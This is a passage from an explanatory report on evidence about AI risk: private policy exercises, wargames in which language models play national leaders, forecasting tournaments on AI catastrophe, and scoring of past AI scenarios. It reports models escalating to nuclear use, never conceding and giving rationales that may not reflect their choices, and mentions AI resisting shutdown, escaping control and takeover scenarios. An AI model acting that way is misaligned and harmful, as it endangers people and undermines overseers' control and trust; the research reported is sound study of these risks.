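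Organizers can protect speakers and still let others check part of the work. Canada's 2025 workshop on AI and national security used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also invited participants to comment on a draft of their report, so anyone who thought it misrepresented the discussion could object. The final text still does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. Smith and colleagues published the number of officials and analysts in each group, which shows that one group was mostly junior analysts without naming anyone. RAND could publish similar counts for decisions, such as how many of the six Two Moonshots groups recommended talks with China.

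Secrecy is harder to justify when an exercise leads to policy. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". If a private exercise persuades officials that a measure is necessary, legislators need to know what scenario the players faced and which options the organisers offered, so they can tell whether the players came up with the measure themselves or the organisers suggested it.

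Companies could give a full account of each exercise to a body such as the AI Security Institute and publish only the date, the scenario, the number of participants and the changes they made. They could also keep their notes for later release. Historians can compare RAND's two Cold War Games today because the records survived in archives, though no outsider could have checked them in the 1950s. But records released decades later would be of little use to people making decisions about AI now.

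## Wargames in which language models play the leaders

In the CSIS exercise Red Kraken, an AI agent played the Chinese government against American lawmakers. Some researchers let language models play every government. League and Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, expect such games to allow hundreds of runs in hours, while human players would manage dozens over months. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they also value the control this gives researchers, who can change one sentence of the instructions and keep everything else the same. Models are also always available, while senior officials may not be. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* opens with a Pentagon game to which the organisers invited four-star generals but got their substitutes.

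In the 1980s RAND built a wargaming system in which programs following expert-written rules could take a human player's place. Heavily automated games led to nuclear war more often than games between people. The programs could only handle games with a fixed list of moves, but language models can read and write ordinary prose, so they can also play the free-form political games that RAND's social scientists preferred.

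### How a turn runs

A game starts with a role prompt that tells the model who it is playing. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues told each model that it made military and foreign policy decisions for one of eight invented nations. They described the nations' histories and goals and listed 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They did not tell the models that this was a simulation.

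The program then adds the state of the world, including each nation's military capacity and income, past actions and any messages. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions and sends any number of messages. All eight nations decide without seeing each other's choices for that turn. Each action raises or lowers the nations' scores by fixed amounts, and another language model summarises the consequences. The new scores and the summary go into the next turn's prompts. A run lasts 14 turns, and the model makes all 8 × 14 = 112 sets of decisions.

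*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a wargame system the two built at IQT Labs, part of an organisation that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Each player model describes in its own words what it would do, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Another model, the "control", turns all the plans into a story of what happens over the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt was enough to produce events that no leader had ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks. People can play any role, including the control.

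A model that adjudicates can be as biased as a human facilitator, and it also makes different mistakes. Snow Globe's control sometimes repeated itself from one move to the next or invented plans no player had made. Wargamers have long dealt with unreliable umpires, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies their adjudication practices to AI systems that grade other AI systems.

### Escalation in the 2024 experiments

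Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, an early form of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. One model played all eight nations in each run. Each run started either in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers sorted the nations' actions by severity and added them up to get an escalation score.

All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the world started at peace. They built up arms against each other, and their escalation scores jumped unpredictably. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI). Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately because it was unlike the models that companies sell. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would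 have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same wargame. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, were asked to advise the US President. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese crew members, whatever the team recommended. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated the same discussions, with ten teams of six invented players in each of eight versions of the scenario, or 80 games for each set-up.

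The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This count gives gathering intelligence and opening fire equal weight. GPT-3.5 scored best on it but was also the most likely of the three models to fire on Chinese boats. GPT-3.5 fired more often when the briefing included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

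The simulated advisers also agreed with each other too easily, in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Making every adviser a pacifist, or every adviser an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the decisions. A government could hardly use such a simulation to predict how a change of president or cabinet would affect a crisis.

Hogan and Brennen got a different result with Snow Globe. Two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both wanted a disputed province, and each leader was either a dove or a hawk. With two doves, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs. With a dove in Azuristan and a hawk in Crimsonia it broke out in 4, and with two hawks in 14. Hogan and Brennen took this as evidence that personalities can affect the outcome. But the prompt for the Crimsonian hawk gave it the goal of unifying its people "even if it requires starting a war". The experiment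 therefore shows that a model will act on permission to fight, but not that it can simulate a warlike personality.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers, with one model leading each side. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a struggle for resources, a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike.

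Every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. It chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to that player.

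The table shows how often each model crossed four thresholds in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of their choices.

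GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games against other models. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted from this record that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear campaign against military targets, which it described as "controlled", and the accident rule turned the campaign into all-out war.

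Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the scenarios' other features. The games also gave the models reasons to fight. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cost a country its allies, and every game ended with a winner. The human players in Intelligence Rising also took their greatest risks near the end of a game that somebody could win.

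### Is it the model or the game?

League and Dawson expected to see the same thing when they set two AI-led nuclear states, Red and Blue, against each other in a border dispute. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the final version, in which Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

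League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin because they ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in more than their objectives, since their models could write any move while his chose from a menu. They write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations, and that their results call this into question. Payne reports tactical use in 64 to 86 percent of games, depending on the model. His 95 percent figure is the share of games in which both sides sent nuclear signals.

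There are at least two rival explanations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about how crises calm down. Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves and attributes a strategic personality to each.

Neither the scenario nor the model alone explains Payne's results. GPT-5.2 went from rarely using nuclear weapons to using them constantly when the scenario changed, which a fixed personality can't explain. Claude typically escalated to threatening strategic strikes with or without a deadline, so the scenario doesn't explain everything either. The earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues raises the same doubt about whether the game or the model drove the results, because its nations were given written goals, and some of them wanted to change the world order.

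Other studies confirm that small changes in the set-up affect how models play. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that prompting in a language other than English, such as Japanese, can make a model's play safer in a board game between fictional nations. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) had seven models play a simple three-player game and changed only the rule that decided who suffered the consequences. The models' behaviour changed with the rule, which is clean evidence of cause and effect, though players could not talk and the only possible loss was elimination.

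League and Dawson propose an experiment to find out what leads models to use nuclear weapons in these games. It would take a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, split among four versions of the game, with and without a set objective and with and without a menu of moves. Suppose each version gets 100 runs, and adding an objective raises the share of runs with nuclear use from 10 to 60 percent, while adding a menu raises it by only 5 points. The objective would then be the main cause, at least for that model in that crisis. If the model used nuclear weapons in most runs of all four versions, the training text or the model's own tendencies would be the likelier cause.

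Newer models still escalate, at least in games that give them something to win. Even if the objective causes the escalation, the models would not be safe to consult, because a government that asks an AI system for advice will normally tell it the government's goal, and settling a dispute on its own terms is a common goal for a government.

### AI advisers and human leaders

People use these games to learn either how an AI system would behave if officials consulted it in a crisis, or what human leaders would do, with the AI as a cheap substitute for them. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie accept games between models as a way of studying models, but call it a "category error" to treat them as wargames. In their view, the purpose of a wargame is to study how people think under pressure, and its players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they might never mention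 in an interview.

In research on AI advisers, differences between a model's behaviour and a human's are a useful finding. Games for this research should resemble the way officials would really use the system, with the same model, similar instructions and a person who can ignore the advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear strike in 20 percent of simulated crises. If leaders follow that recommendation one time in a hundred, it leads to a strike in 0.2 percent of crises, but if they have come to trust the system and follow it half the time, the figure is 10 percent. Games between models can estimate how often a model recommends a strike, but not how often leaders will follow the advice.

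Games that mix human players with AI can show how people use its advice when they make decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends wargames as a way to learn how AI that supports military decisions could change a nuclear crisis. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers work with AI assistants and report what helped. These games are unclassified and concern future office work, which is far from a nuclear crisis, but they do put a person between the AI's advice and the decision.

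To use these games to predict what human leaders would do, a researcher has to show that the models decide as those leaders would. Running the game more times doesn't show this. League and Dawson compare repeating the runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Suppose real governments would go to war in 20 percent of crises of a certain kind, while a model playing them does so in 70 percent. With 20 runs, the researcher's estimate would probably fall between 50 and 90 percent. A thousand runs would narrow it to between 67 and 73 percent, which looks far more authoritative but is still about 50 points too high.

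Among these experiments, the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is the most direct check on this use, and the models failed it on many of the actions. The experts they were compared with were playing a game and may themselves choose differently from a real president. The experiments that Avin and colleagues cited in favour of role-play tested people, so their results don't transfer to models. For nuclear war, there are no real decisions to compare with the models' choices.

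Models may also repeat history instead of reacting to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Models can also be biased for or against particular countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. A model with that bias might play a Russian president as Western writers imagine him, much as the mostly Western players of Intelligence Rising may have done with China.

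*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame the institute ran in November 2025. An off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries in an Arctic crisis. The designers gave it weights for Russian priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and limits on escalation. The aim was to test whether it could imitate a state credibly. Attachés are good judges of that, but they can only compare the system with their own picture of Russia. If that picture is mistaken and the designers share it, the exercise would not reveal the mistake.

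League and Dawson think the two questions will become harder to separate. They expect people and AI systems to make decisions together, and want to redefine wargaming as the study of decision-makers of any kind. If they are right, games with only human players will also become a poor guide to real crises. That supports adding AI advisers to human games much more strongly than it supports removing the human players.

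### What users want, and what critics demand first

Most military users want AI to help run games played by people. Small Wars Journal reports that AI cut adjudication from hours to minutes in US Air Force exercises, and that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory uses language models to write scenarios and replay games. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College wants students to practise planning campaigns more often, and takes inspiration from "Free Kriegsspiel", the umpire-led style of play that Verdy du Vernois proposed in 1876. In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre ran an experiment on whether people and AI can work together throughout a wargame (*From Strategy to Code*, 2025).

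These are good reasons to use language models, even if a model doesn't decide as a president would. An officer can learn from a game with a somewhat unrealistic opponent, as long as nobody later cites the opponent's moves as a forecast. The risk of that grows when an organisation that bought the software for training starts using the results for planning, because the output looks the same in both cases.

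In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) examined language models in open-ended wargames, including those that experts use to explore strategy. Two of them, Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin, demand in a 2026 position paper that any game played by language models have an auditable safety case before it informs policy. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems such as nuclear reactors, and whoever wants to operate the system has to prove that it is safe enough.

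A ministry might want to use such a game to decide whether sending more ships to the Taiwan Strait would deter China. These experiments suggest that the ministry would have to show that the answer stays the same when the model, language, objective or adjudicator changes, and that the simulated Chinese leaders resemble real ones in crises where the record is known. It could probably meet the first requirement with enough money and computing time. The second may be impossible to meet for a nuclear crisis, in which case the ministry would have to use the game only to suggest questions for human experts.

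Games between models are at least easier to audit than the private exercises that RAND and the AI companies hold, because a program can save every prompt and decision. Rivera and colleagues published their code and data, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the code to measure whether models choose targets that would be illegal or morally harmful to attack. Payne also published his code and results.

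An auditor may be unable to reproduce an earlier run because companies update their models. League and Dawson suggest keeping a fixed copy on local computers, but that may exclude the most advanced systems, the ones leaders might consult. The saved reasoning can also mislead an auditor, because a model's written explanation of a move does not always reflect how the model chose it. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its last-turn nuclear campaign was meant to be "strictly limited", but an auditor would still have to check what the model ordered.

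## Forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs some idea of how likely one is. Games can't provide an estimate, and most scenario writers don't try to. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, has asked for probabilities from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In the institute's first tournament, the typical AI expert thought human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did.

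### Turning a fear into a question

In *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters how likely such an attack was by 1 July 2026. The attack had to make substantial use of AI and disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries, and a government agency, a major security firm or a similar body had to link it to a state. A two-hour outage was enough, but spying that disrupted nothing didn't count. The deadline and criteria made the forecasts possible to score, unlike the general claim that a state might use AI to attack another country's infrastructure. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4 percent, and the question resolved as "no".

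A forecast of 4 percent has two possible Brier scores, which are squared errors, so lower is better:

- No attack: (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016
- Attack: (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster minimizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 4 percent and reports it, her expected score is 0.04 × 0.9216 + 0.96 × 0.0016 = 0.0384. If she reports 20 percent to seem prudent, it worsens to 0.064. If she rounds down to zero, it is 0.04, only slightly worse than for the honest answer, so the Brier score does little to discourage carelessness about rare events.

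Precise wording can also exclude events that seem to qualify. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

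A forecast for 2100 has no Brier score until the outcome is known, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to calculate one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The institute instead uses reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and scores better the closer those predictions are. This gives forecasters a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it measures how well they know each other's opinions, which may all be wrong.

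### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. Participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams over four stages. They also explained their forecasts in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000.

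| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, higher than their estimate for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Sceptics in the teams argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. Others replied that an AI system might have many methods, including engineered diseases, and would need to succeed only once.

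The definitions leave out a lot of what the scenario writers fear. The race ending of AI 2027 would count as extinction, but a future in which a small committee uses its superintelligence to rule permanently would count as neither outcome. A forecaster could therefore give a low number in the table and still expect the century to go badly.

The expert medians come from only about 30 AI specialists, who may not have been typical. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

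### Why the argument moved so few people

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

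Participants offered more ordinary explanations in comments under the institute's announcement. One said his team was made up of a dozen mostly anonymous users, and that he often waited over a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Closer contact between the worried and sceptical groups also failed to change their views much, which suggests that the format was not the main problem. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two sides worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030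 and whose answers would change their minds most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous, which explains why so little that happens before 2030 would settle it.

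### The first results come in

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
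| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasters also found that superforecasters' predictions were further off than those of AI experts. However, the mistakes on the four results above are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

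Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. In the same way, a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one happens.

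The AI experts judged AI progress better, but that is little reason to trust their higher risk estimates. The institute found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and any view of the long-term risks. An estimate of extinction risk also depends on whether capable systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them, neither of which a mathematics test measures.

Evidence from older forecasts doesn't favour either group in general. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997, some with a 25-year horizon. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would seek nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

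### Asking what follows if AGI arrives

After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AGI would do than about whether it is coming. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 AI experts answered and the second question, unlike the first, didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction.

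Conditional questions can connect a scenario to a probability. AI 2027 and several other scenarios include the theft of a leading American model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that China steals one by the end of 2027. She puts the chance of armed conflict between China and the United States by 2030 at 10 percent if the theft happens and 4 percent if it doesn't. Her overall probability of conflict is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 5.2 percent. The scenario's writer can argue that 10 percent is too low without having to show that the theft is likely. When 2028 begins, the forecaster also knows which of her two estimates to use.

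If the theft never happens, nobody can score the 10 percent forecast. The two numbers also don't show that preventing the theft would reduce the danger by six points. China might be more likely to steal a model when relations are already bad, and bad relations make conflict more likely with or without a theft.

In 2020, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried another way of getting from scenarios to probabilities. It wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tensions between the United States and China, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). CSET's *Future Indices* explains that a crowd then forecast measurable indicators, and the researchers looked for departures from past trends. Their preliminary results favoured two outcomes, both with rising tension and more Pentagon spending on AI research. The crowd's forecasts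 of the indicators can be checked within a few years, but someone still has to judge which indicators belong to which scenario.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a larger project in which the institute surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, every month. In May and June 2026, the institute asked about the same kind of AI catastrophe as in 2022, under two scenarios for AI in 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

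| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even under the rapid scenario, the figure for 2100 is lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022. The newer panel is about ten times larger and includes economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure may reflect a panel less dominated by people who were already worried, rather than experts becoming less worried.

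*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the wording of these scenarios. Even the slow one includes disputed advances, such as those in household robots. An expert who expects less progress has no scenario to choose, so "slow" does not mean the least that could happen.

The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Superforecasters therefore expect serious accidents and attacks involving AI, but in 2022 they doubted that these would grow into something that kills a tenth of humanity.

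An earlier survey, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all desk work at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's year as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

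The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### War over Taiwan and a treaty with China

Fewer public forecasts cover relations between the United States and China. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that both countries would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 19 percent before 2030, 30 percent before 2035 and 40 percent before 2040. These figures, from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), date from mid-2025, well before the two leaders discussed AI in Beijing. A treaty could satisfy the question and still be much weaker than those in the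 hopeful endings of AI 2027 or the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, so those endings should be less likely than the figures suggest.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could come before advanced AI and greatly change when it arrives. It asks forecasters to say when their models leave out such shocks and to estimate how likely they are. Conditional questions suit this well because a forecaster can give one date for AGI with a war over Taiwan and another without. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, a survey of nearly 450 strategists in late 2025, respondents pointed to both a conflict over Taiwan and human-level AI within ten years. Nobody pays or scores respondents to such a survey, so it is better evidence of strategists' worries than of what will happen.

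### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer many more questions than human panels, and on short-term questions they are now about as accurate as skilled people. Metaculus compares bots with a team of ten professionals. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August, with the professionals ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

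The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) similarly concluded that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had already objected to this kind of comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the models answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and bots answered the same questions.

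*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes another weakness in ForecastBench. On some questions, forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. A model could therefore score well on these questions mainly by copying the market.

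A good record of forecasting Tesla's deliveries is little evidence that a forecast for 2100 is accurate. An AI system has no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than a person does, and its long-range forecasts take just as long to check.

### Can anyone be calibrated at one in a thousand?

Forecasters are calibrated if events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Critics object that nobody can check this for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 independent disasters a 0.1 percent chance each, and another gives each 1 percent. The chance that none happens is 90 percent if the first forecaster is right and still 37 percent if the second is. Seeing no disasters would therefore only weakly favour the first forecaster, and forecasts of human extinction can't be tested over a hundred trials.

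Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the format of the question. Readers of the tournament announcement noted that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but the tournament had not tested this. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) found that researchers often repeat poorly made estimates of existential risk when better ones exist. It recommended wider use of structured methods for collecting expert judgement.

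One reply is that many decisions don't need a precise number. Among eight billion people, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 percent chance means 240 million. Either figure would justify a large effort that worked. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned this way. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The reply fails for choices with large downsides, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, where an eightfold difference in the risk could change the decision.

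Forecasters can also break an unlikely outcome into conditional steps with larger probabilities. They might ask whether a leading model will resist being shut down in tests by 2028, whether a company will deploy it anyway, and whether it will escape control if deployed. They can score forecasts on the first question within two years, and on the second if its condition is met. Superforecasters and AI experts may differ most on the last step, from losing control of a system to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, which nobody can test safely.

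## How the dated predictions compare with events up to December 2026

Forecasters can also score a scenario once its dates have passed. They can now score at least part of three famous ones: Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years 2022 to 2026, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. By December 2026, AI had developed roughly as they described, and in some respects faster, but governments' behavior had matched them less closely. The theft of a leading model, the government takeover and the loss of control to AI are all set in 2027 or later, so nobody can score those predictions yet.

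### A story about 2026, written in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described five years of future AI progress more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued year by year. He later used the same method for AI 2027. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story. Collier (2026) went through the story with him after 2026 had begun, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

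| Original wording | For | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so" | 2023 | OpenAI reached about $2 billion a year, while training a large model cost $100 million or more | Right |
| China and the US are "in a full-on chip battle now" | 2024 | The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 | Right, but the battle began earlier |
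| "The chip shortage starts to finally let up" | 2024 | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| AIs play the board game Diplomacy "as well as human experts" | 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Three years late |
| "What's cool is making them run longer" before they answer | 2025 | Companies trained models to reason at length | Right |
| AI products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet" | 2026 | No large effect on growth so far | Right |
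| The internet is "divided into territories" with their own propaganda | 2026 | Some new networks appeared, but no such division | Wrong |

Kokotajlo reached several of the correct predictions by asking what engineers would do next with models that predict text. He expected them to train the models to chat, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then to work in groups that check each other's output. Companies did roughly that, in that order. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

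*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scores 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct claims, 9 ambiguous or partly correct ones and 7 wrong ones. The share of fully correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims, such as "The hype is building", were almost certain to come true and deserve no credit.

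Graders can also disagree about whether the same prediction came true. Kokotajlo wrote of 2024 that "we don't see anything substantially bigger", meaning that companies would stop training ever larger models. The evaluator counted this among his most impressive predictions, but in the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo accepted that it was wrong because companies did train some bigger models that year.

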